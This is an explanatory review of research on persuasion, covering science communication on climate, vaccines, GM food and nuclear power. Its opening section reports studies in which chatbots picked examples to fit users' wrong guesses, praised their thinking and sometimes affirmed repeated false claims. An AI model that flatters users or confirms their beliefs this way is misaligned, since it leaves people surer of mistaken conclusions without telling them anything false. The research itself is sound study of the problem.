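Researchers told the models in these experiments to take a side. Someone exploring a hunch with an ordinary chatbot gives no such instruction, and the chatbot may agree with her. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that it can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't care whether her hunch proves right.

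Let h be a possible explanation of something, d₀ the evidence the user has already seen and d₁ the next piece. By Bayes' rule, her belief in h after seeing both is proportional to:

p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The first term is the probability of the new evidence if h is true, and the second is how strongly she believed h beforehand. If the evidence comes from an unbiased sample of the world, wrong explanations predict it badly and lose support as more arrives.

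Now suppose that she tells the chatbot her best guess and it picks an example to fit. If people state each guess as often as their beliefs would suggest, the chatbot's examples turn up exactly as often as those beliefs already predicted. Averaged over many users and examples, the result is:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

As a group, the users have learned nothing, but each one becomes surer of her guess because she keeps seeing examples that fit it.

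Wason's number puzzle shows how a user can overestimate the evidence a chatbot gives her. Suppose she knows that 2, 4, 6 follows a rule about even numbers up to 20, but not whether the numbers must go up by two or can be any three even numbers. Only 8 sequences fit the narrow rule, while 1,000 fit the broad one. If someone drew 8, 10, 12 at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, that draw would be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, and she would be right to be nearly certain that the narrow rule was the true one. But a chatbot that had heard her guess that the numbers go up by two would offer 8, 10, 12 under either rule. The true likelihood ratio is then one, as it is when an inspector who passes every reactor passes another, and she is wrong to treat the example as a random draw.

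Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of the puzzle in which any three even numbers fitted the rule. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and said how confident they were. The first set was always 2, 4, 6, and GPT-5.1 supplied the other two.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
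|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The examples chosen to fit a wrong guess also fitted the true rule, so people became more confident in the guess without being told anything false. Wason's students had misled themselves in the same way by choosing their own examples, whereas in this study the chatbot supplied them.

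Batista and Griffiths had not planned the most striking comparison, between random examples and the chatbot's own choices. More people also dropped out of the group that saw random examples, perhaps out of frustration. Even if all those dropouts had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule, so the difference is probably real. It may not carry over to a topic like nuclear safety, where people start with stronger views and the chatbot has actual evidence to draw on.

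Models also differ in how readily they give in. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated the same false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Even a model that never endorses a falsehood could still choose examples that suit the user. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is wrong, so they may not be on their guard.

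### Outside the laboratory

People who want support for a theory they believe can get it from an agreeable chatbot, and have little reason to use one that will argue with them. In the experiments, researchers assigned participants a chatbot that argued with them and paid them for their time. The conversations about British policy in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up a similar conversation on their own. Participants in the 2025 study averaged seven exchanges when they needed only two to get paid, so pay was not their only reason to continue, but they had already agreed to take part in a survey.

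People who distrust AI are also harder to persuade. In the 2024 experiments, the conversations had larger effects on people who trusted AI and public institutions, although even those with very little trust in AI moved by an estimated 7 to 14 points. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked Americans to check climate claims with ChatGPT. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher credibility ratings than those who didn't, though the doubters may still have changed their views.

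The effects seem to last longer for conspiracy beliefs than for political attitudes. Belief in conspiracy theories stayed down for two months, but in the 2025 study, only 36% to 42% of the change in political attitudes remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One untested explanation is that people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration that weaken the change, while few people hear new evidence about the moon landing.

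The experiments give more reason to think that facts can change attitudes. The chatbots shifted opinions on policy, and Altay and colleagues' arguments made people more favourable to GM food. In both cases, people received an argument for a conclusion, as in the minimum wage videos, rather than a single statistic, as in Lilley and Wheaton's study.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that factual conversations with AI durably reduced belief in these theories and made people more favourable towards Jews. The change in belief may have caused the change in attitude, or the conversations may have influenced each separately. The study had support from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

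Conversations with AI can also change behaviour, at least briefly. In the last of the 2026 experiments on persuasion, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

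## Telling people what scientists and doctors agree on

A consensus message contains one claim about what experts think, such as that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, or that nine in ten doctors trust a vaccine. The chatbots that changed people's opinions on British policy, by contrast, made dozens of factual claims in each conversation. Few people can check a climate model or judge a vaccine trial, but they can find out what experts have concluded.

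Telling people what experts agree on gives them new information only if they have the wrong idea of what experts think, and many do. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that journalists may be partly responsible, because they give both sides equal time without saying how many experts are on each.

### From agreement to policy

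The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues call perceived agreement among scientists a "gateway belief". *The gateway (mis)belief model* restates their theory that people who learn that scientists agree about climate change become more convinced that it is happening and more worried about it. According to the theory, these changes make them more willing to support public action. The theory assumes that people use the rule of thumb that experts who agree are probably right.

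People may not agree on who the experts are, however. Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failure*, argues that people find experts more credible when the experts seem to share their values. Someone who sees climate scientists as political opponents might accept that 97% of them agree that humans are warming the climate, but not treat this as evidence, because they think the scientists would say so whatever the data showed.

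*The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (Kahan, 2017) found a problem with an experiment that van der Linden and colleagues had published in 2015 as evidence for their model. In the experiment, 1,104 Americans answered questions about climate change twice. In between, ten groups read a version of the 97% message and an eleventh read unrelated news. The published averages showed small rises in belief, worry and support for action, but they combined the people who had read the message with those who had not. Kahan instead compared these two sets of people.

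*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with 10,527 people. One third read the 97% message, another third read that message and also that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and the control group read neither. The table shows how much readers of the 97% message differed from the control group in each experiment.

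| | 2015 experiment (gap in points out of 100) | 27 countries (effect in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 12.8 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 2.5 | 0.02 |

In both experiments, people learned what scientists think but hardly changed their own views. In the 2015 experiment, only the first gap was statistically significant, but the control group had only about 100 people, so the experiment could not reliably detect gaps smaller than four or five points. Kahan was right that it did not show an effect on beliefs or policy support, but it was too small to rule one out.

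The original analysis had seemed to confirm the whole chain because its statistical model estimated the message's effect only on perceived agreement and used correlations for the later links. People who saw more agreement among scientists were also more worried, but worried people may be more inclined to believe that scientists agree. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, a reply by the model's creators, maintains that the message influenced beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, through those beliefs. It also reports a large replication.

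The 27-country experiment was big enough to detect small effects, and it found them for beliefs and, less certainly, for worry. After reading the message, about 54% of people were more convinced that humans cause climate change than the average person in the control group. That figure would be 50% if the message had no effect. The evidence weakly suggested that the message did not affect policy support. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference to people's own views.

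These results do not quite refute the chain, because the effect shrinks at every link. The message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and belief in human causation by 0.10, so about a fifth of the first change carried over to the second. If half of the change in belief had carried over to policy support, the effect there would have been 0.05, within the study's margin of error. Van der Linden and colleagues could therefore be right about the psychology, but such a small effect would be of little use to a campaigner.

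The messages may also have had little to correct, because participants thought before reading them that about 85% of scientists agreed. Someone who believes that has little reason to change her view of the climate on learning that the figure is 97%. The participants were volunteers, and two thirds had degrees, so the general public in these countries may estimate the figure less accurately.

Kahan's objection implies that people who distrust climate scientists should resist the message. Većkalov and colleagues found instead that people with less trust, and probably those further to the political right, revised their estimates of scientific agreement more, apparently because their estimates had started lower. But these comparisons were of what people thought scientists believed, and people can correct that estimate while still thinking the scientists are wrong.

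Other trials mostly fit the same pattern. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus statement in a news article and tested it on 1,048 people. The article raised people's estimates of scientific agreement about as much as the statement alone did, but neither affected any other attitude to climate change. Kahan describes an American experiment in which the message made people more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, but not more likely to support policies against it. The change in belief had disappeared six months later. Two other studies found that consensus messages backfired among some Americans on the right, but the 27-country experiment gives little reason to expect this elsewhere.

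Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that people gave higher estimates of agreement after reading a number than after reading a description in words. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, the consensus message alone raised perceived agreement by about 20 points, but a misleading message shown afterward erased almost all of that gain. Warning people about misinformation before they saw the misleading message preserved a third of the gain, and a more detailed warning preserved two thirds.

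### What Czech doctors thought

The strongest evidence for consensus messages comes from vaccination against COVID-19. In February 2021, the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join, helped Bartoš and colleagues survey its members. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. Only a quarter of the doctors contacted took part, and those who favoured vaccination might have been more likely to reply, but 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated.

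The researchers then asked 2,101 Czech adults to guess the results. On average, they thought 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. In March 2021, when only 9% of the participants had been vaccinated, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of them three charts of the doctors' answers. The other half saw nothing about the survey. Over the next eight months, both groups regularly reported whether they had been vaccinated.

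From July, when any adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were between 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points more likely to have had one, depending on which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for. The gap was still there at the end of November, after months of government campaigns and a severe wave of infections, and it was about as large for intentions to get a booster. Since a quarter or more of the control group remained unvaccinated, roughly one in seven people who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated got a vaccine because of the charts.

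Participants might have lied to please the researchers, but their answers held up when a different survey company asked them again and when the researchers checked official vaccination certificates. The size of the effect is less certain, because the lower estimate has a margin of error of about three points, so the true figure could be less than one point or more than six. Oddly, two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were only 5 points higher than the control group's. Perhaps they forgot the number but remembered that doctors approved of the vaccines.

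Two Polish experiments did not find the same benefit. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) first surveyed 699 people and found that those who thought more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe were much less worried about them (a correlation of −0.70). Despite this strong correlation, telling other people about the scientists' agreement raised perceived agreement for at least a week but did not significantly change attitudes to the vaccines or intentions to have one.

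Timing may explain the difference between the two countries. When the first Polish experiment ran in December 2021, vaccines had been freely available for months, and nearly half the population was still unvaccinated. Most Poles who were open to persuasion had probably made up their minds, whereas most Czechs saw the charts before they had to decide. The Polish experiments also had only about 1,660 participants in total, too few to rule out an effect of three or four points. An American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, did improve attitudes, but its sample was small and unrepresentative.

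The Czech message had two advantages over the climate messages, because it corrected a larger error and concerned a choice that each person could make alone. A person who learns that her doctor would get the vaccine has a direct reason to get it herself, but learning that scientists agree on the cause of climate change does not tell her whether to support a carbon tax.

### Vaccine messages that failed

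Health agencies more often give parents facts about vaccines and diseases than figures about what doctors think. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested four such messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, mostly in wording taken from the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A nationally representative sample of 1,759 American parents each saw one of the messages or, for comparison, a text about feeding birds.

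| Message | Effect on beliefs | Effect on intention to vaccinate a future child |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that MMR does not cause autism | Fewer parents believed that vaccines cause autism | Lower among parents least favourable to vaccines |
| Symptoms and dangers of the three diseases | No significant change | No significant change |
| A mother's story of her baby's measles | More parents expected serious side effects | No significant change |
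| Photographs of sick children | More parents believed that vaccines cause autism | No significant change |

None of the four messages in the trial made parents more willing to vaccinate. Among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, an estimated 70% of the control group were very likely to give a future child the MMR vaccine, compared with 45% of those who had read the evidence about autism. The evidence corrected the false belief about autism but made these parents less willing to vaccinate, perhaps because it brought other worries about vaccines to mind.

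The story and the photographs may have failed for a different reason. Both were meant to make parents fear the diseases, but frightened parents may also become more anxious about the vaccine. Something similar happened when Kahan's team told people that nanotechnology could protect them from biological weapons.

These parents answered a question about a hypothetical child minutes after reading a text, so the results show little about what they would do at a clinic. *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior* (Clayton, Flynn and colleagues, 2021) checked behaviour using Vermont's immunisation registry. In one trial, parents read the health department's standard letter, a version stressing that most Vermont parents vaccinate, a version correcting myths, or no letter. A second trial involved parents whose children were overdue for vaccines. Neither new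 version improved attitudes, intentions or vaccination rates in the following months, compared with the standard letter or no letter.

The first Vermont trial was a weak test of whether such letters persuade hesitant parents, because it included few of them. Parents needed to score only 6.7 out of 100 on a hesitancy scale to qualify, and fewer than a quarter of those in the main analysis had ever delayed a vaccine. The researchers also divided the 678 parents into four groups, so they could have missed an effect as small as the one in the Czech Republic.

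Some simpler messages have done better. *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* reports an experiment that tested four messages about COVID-19 vaccines. Parents who read a short statement about safety rated their intention to vaccinate at 2.70 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.68 in the control group. A longer statement about safety had no significant effect, and neither did messages about protecting the child or the family. The short statement may have worked because it was easy to take in, but because the experiment tested four messages, the result could also be due to chance.

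Clayton and colleagues also mention a Louisiana campaign that slightly increased vaccination among older people by sending them reminder postcards. A reminder can work on people who already want the vaccine, so it does not have to change anyone's mind.

### An environmentalist who changed his mind

Messages about the scientific consensus on GM food have had mixed results. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* also covered GM food. Some participants read that scientific agreement was high and others that it was low, and changes in how much agreement people perceived led to changes in their beliefs. Other trials found little effect, or an effect only on people who were not already inclined to oppose GM food.

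Hasell, Lyons and colleagues, in *Improving GM consensus acceptance through reduced reactance and climate change-based message targeting*, looked for a way to persuade opponents of genetic modification. They theorized that people resist messages that seem to pressure them, a response psychologists call reactance, and that a personal story would feel less like pressure than a statement of scientific consensus.

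The experiment used three clips from a speech by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had come to accept the evidence that GM food is safe. In the first, he stated the scientific conclusions directly. In the second, he described how he had held mistaken beliefs about GM food and changed them. In the third, he told a similar story but also compared the science of GM food with the science of climate change, arguing that people should follow the evidence on both. A control group read about baseball. The table shows how much each clip raised the answers of the 1,157 American participants on a five-point scale, compared with the control group.

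| Clip | Scientists' confidence that GM food is as safe as other food | Participants' own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | +0.43 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Story | +0.31 | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Story with climate comparison | +0.38 | +0.34 |

All three clips taught people what scientists think, and the direct statement did so at least as well as the stories. Only the story with the climate comparison significantly changed people's own views, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But its lead over the other two clips could be due to chance, and it ran for over three minutes, twice as long as either.

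Environmentalists felt more pressured by the direct statement than other people did, and the climate comparison seems to have reduced that feeling. Among people with strong environmental views, those who saw the comparison scored about half a point lower on a five-point measure of reactance than those who saw the direct statement. People with weak environmental views showed no such difference. Hasell and colleagues found that people who felt less pressured were more confident that GM food is safe. Their estimates imply that the reduced pressure would have raised strong environmentalists' confidence by only about 0.13 points.

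Hasell and colleagues call the effects on personal views "very modest". They measured participants' environmentalism after showing them the clips, which could have influenced their answers. They also did not follow up with participants, so the effect may have faded within days. They suggest testing the same comparison on nuclear power, which also divides environmentalists.

### Messengers, values and motives

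Lynas may have been persuasive partly because environmentalists saw him as one of their own. Kahan describes an experiment that tested the messenger's influence more directly. Participants read arguments about whether American schoolgirls should have to be vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The arguments came from fictional experts whose clothes and publications suggested their values. One might have grey hair and a suit, and another a beard and a denim shirt. Participants became more divided when each expert took the side they expected, but the division disappeared when the experts swapped sides. It also shrank substantially when experts with varied values argued on both sides.

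This matches the result of the same team's experiment with experts on nanotechnology, which makes it more credible. But Kahan's article gives no effect sizes, and it describes small shifts in the first nanotechnology experiment as people having "splintered into highly polarized factions", so the HPV effect may also have been smaller than it sounds. The article does not say whether the effect lasted.

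Doctors are the messengers most people trust on vaccines, and the Czech experiment is the best evidence that their opinion can have a lasting effect. But nobody in the experiment saw the same figures from a different profession, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from trust in doctors. Attempts to improve what doctors say to patients have had less consistent results. The review *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy* describes a trial that trained doctors to ask about mothers' concerns, acknowledge them and then give advice. Six months after the programme began, the mothers were no less hesitant, and the doctors were no more confident about discussing vaccines.

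Another approach is to present evidence in a way that does not threaten the audience's values. Kahan suggests telling people who dislike government regulation that nuclear power could help address climate change, since they tend to see nuclear power as a triumph of human ingenuity. The climate comparison in Lynas's speech is a better-documented trial of this approach, and it showed a gain of about a third of a point right after the video.

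Value framing worked less well in the British chatbot study and in the nanotechnology experiments, where a framing that pleased one group worried another. This is a problem for a government publishing a safety report, because the report has to use the same words for everybody.

In *Why Facts Are Not Enough*, Hornsey proposes looking for the motives behind people's stated objections to science and identifies six: ideology, vested interests, a tendency to believe in conspiracies, fears and phobias, a wish to express one's personal identity, and the need to fit in with a group. For example, a parent who says that a vaccine has not had enough testing may be afraid of needles. More data on testing would not ease that fear, but a less frightening appointment might.

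The idea is sensible, but Hornsey's article supports it only with a summary of research on the motives. Testing it would require identifying each person's motive, addressing it, and comparing the result with that of simply answering the objection. Answering objections can be effective on its own. *What Is the State-of-the-Art in Clinical Trials on Vaccine Hesitancy 2015–2020?* describes a trial with 762 American mothers who did not intend to vaccinate their children against HPV. Some saw only a video recommending the vaccine, while others also saw videos answering the concerns they had raised. Answering all their concerns increased mothers' intentions to vaccinate boys, while answering just the main concern was enough to increase intentions to vaccinate girls.

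If those concerns had only been covers for something else, answering them should not have helped. The trial measured intentions rather than vaccinations, but its result is consistent with Royzman and colleagues' view that people who say they fear harm from GM food usually mean it. A communicator can therefore start by answering the objection and look for a hidden motive if that fails. This is also more respectful, because opponents who ask about side effects may reasonably resent an official who treats the question as a sign of some other motive.

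### Persuasion and manipulation

A message that wins people over may not help them think. Kahan says the aim should be the public's "open-minded, unbiased consideration of the best available scientific information", not acceptance of a particular conclusion. But the experiments mostly measure acceptance. A message that made people agree without thinking would score as well as one that made them consider the evidence fairly, so people who chose a campaign's messages by these scores wouldn't know which kind they had chosen.

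One reasonable test of a frame is whether it gives people a relevant reason. Lynas's comparison passes, because someone who trusts scientific agreement on climate change should be able to explain why she does not trust it on GM food. Telling opponents of regulation about nuclear power is a harder case, because whether nuclear power could reduce emissions has no bearing on whether the climate is warming. Mentioning nuclear power can still be fair if a person has been rejecting the science because she dislikes one solution, provided the communicator believes nuclear power is an option.

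The choice of messenger raises a similar problem. A health department can fairly ask a conservative doctor who supports a vaccine to speak to conservative parents, because those parents learn something true about who supports it. Kahan's team could dress up fictional experts for an experiment, but a health department that did the same would deceive the public. Even with real experts, the department could mislead its audience by hiding that most people with the same background and training disagreed.

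A consensus message can also mislead by implying that experts have answered a question they have not. Doctors' agreement that a vaccine is safe is good evidence that it is, but whether the government should make it compulsory also depends on how much people value individual choice. Bartoš and colleagues reported only what the doctors had said about trusting, getting and recommending the vaccines. Their charts also showed the 9% of doctors who did not know whether they trusted the vaccines and the 2% who did not trust them.

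## When national opinion did move: nuclear power and AI

The charts of Czech doctors' opinions led about four more people in every hundred to get vaccinated. American support for nuclear energy has changed several times as much outside any experiment, falling from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then rising to 61% in 2025. Opinion on AI has also moved, mostly against it. Polls cannot prove what changed people's minds, because nobody controlled what they heard, but the timing makes some explanations much less likely than others.

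The timing of a change in opinion is a useful guide only if the same pollster keeps asking the same question. Two pollsters can get different answers even when their wording is almost identical. In 2025, the polling company Gallup found 61% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy, while *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reported 72%. Leaving out the 4% who gave Gallup no opinion would raise its figure only to about 64%. Anyone who compared Gallup's 55% in 2023 with Bisconti's 72% in 2025 would see a 17-point rise, most of it due to the change of pollster.

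### Nuclear power since 2001

Gallup (2025) gives results back to 1994 on whether Americans favour nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity, and back to 2001 on how much they worry about the availability and affordability of energy. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W169* (2025) has a shorter series on whether Americans favour building more nuclear plants. The table shows selected years, and a dash means there is no result.

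| Year | Gallup: favour nuclear energy | Gallup: worry "a great deal" about energy | Pew Research Center: favour more plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 46% | 46% | – |
| 2010 | 62% | 38% | – |
| 2011 (days before Fukushima) | 57% | 46% | – |
| 2012 | 57% | 48% | – |
| 2015 | 51% | 28% | – |
| 2016 | 44% | 27% | 43% |
| 2019 | 49% | 28% | 49% |
| 2020 | – | 22% | 43% |
| 2021 | – | 37% | 50% |
| 2022 | 51% | 47% | 54% |
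| 2023 | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| 2025 | 61% | 35% | 59% |

Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) describes a 16-point rise in five years. That is accurate, but 2020 was a low point, and the rise since 2019 is 10 points.

Support was still growing in March 2026, when 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). That share was up from 39% in 2021 and had never been higher since Gallup began asking the question in 2013. A majority opposed having a plant nearby, with 53% against and 45% in favour, but opposition had fallen from 63% in 2001 (Gallup, 2026).

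### Accidents

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked several reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Gallup had finished its yearly American poll five days earlier and found 57% in favour of nuclear energy. A year later, Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reported the same figure. Days after the accident, 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup they were more concerned about a nuclear disaster in the United States, but later that month most still thought American plants were safe. Support may have dipped and recovered between the two polls, but the accident had no lasting effect on it. Support then fell 13 points between 2012 and 2016, a period with no major nuclear accident anywhere.

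For years after the accident, polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found that only about 30% of people in Japan wanted to restart the country's idle reactors. The share rose to 38% in 2022 and 51% in February 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*. The polls began in 2013, so they don't measure how far the accident reduced support, but support stayed low for about a decade and then rose within a year or so.

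Support for restarting reactors has since levelled off. NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) reports that support in the Asahi poll was again 51% in February 2026, although opposition had fallen from 42% to 35%. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) compares two polls by another organisation, which found 48% in favour in July 2022 and 45% in December 2025.

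### Energy prices

The obvious cause of the change in Japan is the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the 2023 Asahi poll, 81% of people said rising energy costs had become a greater burden. Adnkronos' *Many Parties Tolerant of Nuclear Energy Use* (2026) also traces calls for nuclear power to soaring electricity bills, and adds that the government expects AI to increase electricity demand.

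Europeans changed their minds at about the same time. *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions* (Staudenmaier, 2022) reports that 53% of Germans wanted to keep their last nuclear plants open for the time being. The Hungarian think tank Századvég found that the share of EU citizens who wanted a large contribution from nuclear power rose from 26% to 40% in the year to autumn 2022. Opposition fell as much in that year as in the previous five.

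In the United States, prices explain less. Gallup has suggested that American opinion follows them, and *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy* (Riffkin, 2016) attributed the lowest level of support for nuclear energy to cheap petrol, which made other sources of energy seem less necessary. This explanation fits the years from 2012 to 2015, when worry about energy fell by 20 points and support for nuclear energy fell by 6. But support fell another 7 points the next year, when worry hardly changed.

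Other years fit this pattern less well. Americans were as worried about energy in 2001 as in 2011, but support for nuclear power was 11 points lower in 2001. From 2022 to 2025, worry fell by 12 points while support rose by 10. Across the 15 years in which Gallup asked both questions, the correlation between worry and support is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few polls.

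High prices could have a delayed effect if a crisis makes people reconsider nuclear power and they don't change back once their bills fall. That would explain support since 2022, and Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 may have contributed. But it would not explain why support fell after 2012, when people stopped worrying. Bisconti Research (2026) found that people who consider energy a more serious problem are more favourable to nuclear power. That is some evidence for the price explanation, although supporters of nuclear power may also be more inclined to see a problem that it would solve.

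### Climate, safety and party leaders

When Pew asked supporters of new nuclear plants for their main reason in 2025, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon. Only 3% said it could reduce the cost of electricity, and another 9% called it cost-effective. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that climate concern mattered more to supporters than prices, though people may have found the reason after forming the opinion, as Haidt would expect. Pew's figures also cover only one year, so they cannot show that climate concern has grown.

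Climate concern is also unlikely to explain the shift among Republicans. Since 2020, support for new nuclear plants has risen by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Over roughly the same period, the share of Republicans who would give renewable energy priority over fossil fuels fell from 65% to 28%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). Republicans would hardly have turned towards fossil fuels if they were becoming more worried about carbon emissions.

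The effect of new safety evidence is harder to assess, because the polls did not record what evidence people had seen. *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), by the environmental advocacy group ecoAmerica, reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. Every year without an accident is a kind of evidence, but support fell from 2012 to 2016, when there were no accidents either. In Pew's survey, 13% of supporters mentioned safety as a reason for their view and 5% mentioned improved technology, while 44% of opponents mentioned safety, by far their most common reason.

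Europeans warmed to nuclear power between 2021 and 2024, but there is no sign that they did so because they had learned more science. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports that the share of people in the EU who expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect on life in the next 20 years rose from 46% to 56% between surveys in those two years. Over the same period, wrong answers became 7 to 10 points more common on several true-or-false questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. Knowledge may not really have fallen, because some countries used online questionnaires in 2021, which would have let people look up the answers.

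Political leaders are another possible cause of shifts in opinion. Riffkin (2015), in *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%*, points out that American support peaked in 2010, just after President Obama announced loan guarantees for two new reactors. But support among Democrats, which should have risen most if people were following Obama, had already peaked at 54% in 2009.

Party leaders may have mattered more in recent years by agreeing with each other. Republicans and Democrats in Congress both support expanding nuclear power, so few voters have had a partisan reason to oppose it. The gap between the parties was nearly the same in 2020 (about 16 points) and 2025 (17 points). This resembles parallel updating at the national level, although nobody knows whether the two sides were responding to the same information. Americans differ more by sex than by party, with 74% of men and 44% of women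 in favour of more nuclear plants.

By comparison, wind and solar power have divided the two parties' leaders. Republicans turned against both after 2020, and their beliefs about the facts changed as well. They are now 14 percentage points less likely than five years ago to say that solar power is better for the environment than most other sources. Solar panels have not become dirtier in that time. Many Republicans probably turned against solar power first and changed their view of its environmental effects to match, though some may have heard more about mining or lost farmland.

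No single cause explains the change in every country and period. High energy bills are the best explanation for the sudden change in Japan and Europe. In the United States, agreement between the parties probably allowed support to grow among voters of both, but it does not explain why the growth began.

### When people hear that science is politicised

Political conflict could also make people discount scientific evidence. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2013) tested this in *The Politicization of Science and Support for Scientific Innovations* by randomly assigning 1,600 Americans to nine groups of about 178 people in August 2010. A control group rated its support for nuclear energy from 1 to 7, averaging 4.46. The other groups read a short text containing one or two messages before rating theirs.

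In one message, about science in general, some participants read that politicians and others often slant research and pick out whatever suits them, which makes it hard for ordinary people to judge. Others read that science is fairly unbiased because it collects evidence systematically. A separate message contained the argument that nuclear power is better for the environment than coal and oil. Some participants read this argument along with a statement from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, that experts agree nuclear waste can be stored safely deep underground.

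The table shows how each group's support compared with the control group's.

| What participants read about science | No argument for nuclear power | Environmental argument | Environmental argument and expert evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control group | Higher | Higher |
| Science is fairly unbiased | No effect | Over 6% higher | Over 10% higher |
| Politicians distort science | Lower | Lower | Lower |

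Hearing that politicians distort science cancelled the effect of both the argument and the evidence. This is partly reasonable, because a person who thinks politicians quote only the studies they like should learn little from a favourable one. That reasoning would leave her opinion unchanged, but in this experiment support fell below the control group's, even among people who had read no argument to discount.

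A follow-up study provides further evidence that general distrust of science is not a complete explanation. Bolsen and colleagues replaced the environmental argument with a warning about radiation and health, again with or without expert evidence. The warning reduced support for nuclear energy even when participants were told that politicians distort science. If participants had simply stopped believing scientific claims, they should have discounted the warning as well as the environmental argument. Bolsen and colleagues suspect that people who lose faith in science become more cautious about innovations. If so, doubt about the evidence hurts a technology's advocates more than its opponents.

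The experiment is less informative about whether the expert evidence helped. Among people who had read that science is fairly unbiased, support was about four percentage points higher with the evidence than without it, but each group had fewer than 180 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Two weeks after reading two sentences about politicians distorting science, people reported 13% less trust in scientists' decisions about new technologies than a control group, and 10% less support for carbon nanotubes. It would be surprising if two sentences had such a large and lasting effect, since people often hear similar complaints in the news. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

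After Fukushima, the researchers ran a nearly identical experiment with students. Support for nuclear energy was about 6% lower in every group than before the accident, but the messages had roughly the same effects.

### The turn against AI

Americans have become more negative about AI over roughly the same period in which they warmed to nuclear power. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, all based on random samples. In the Pew survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose an answer in between. The concerned outnumbered the excited by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

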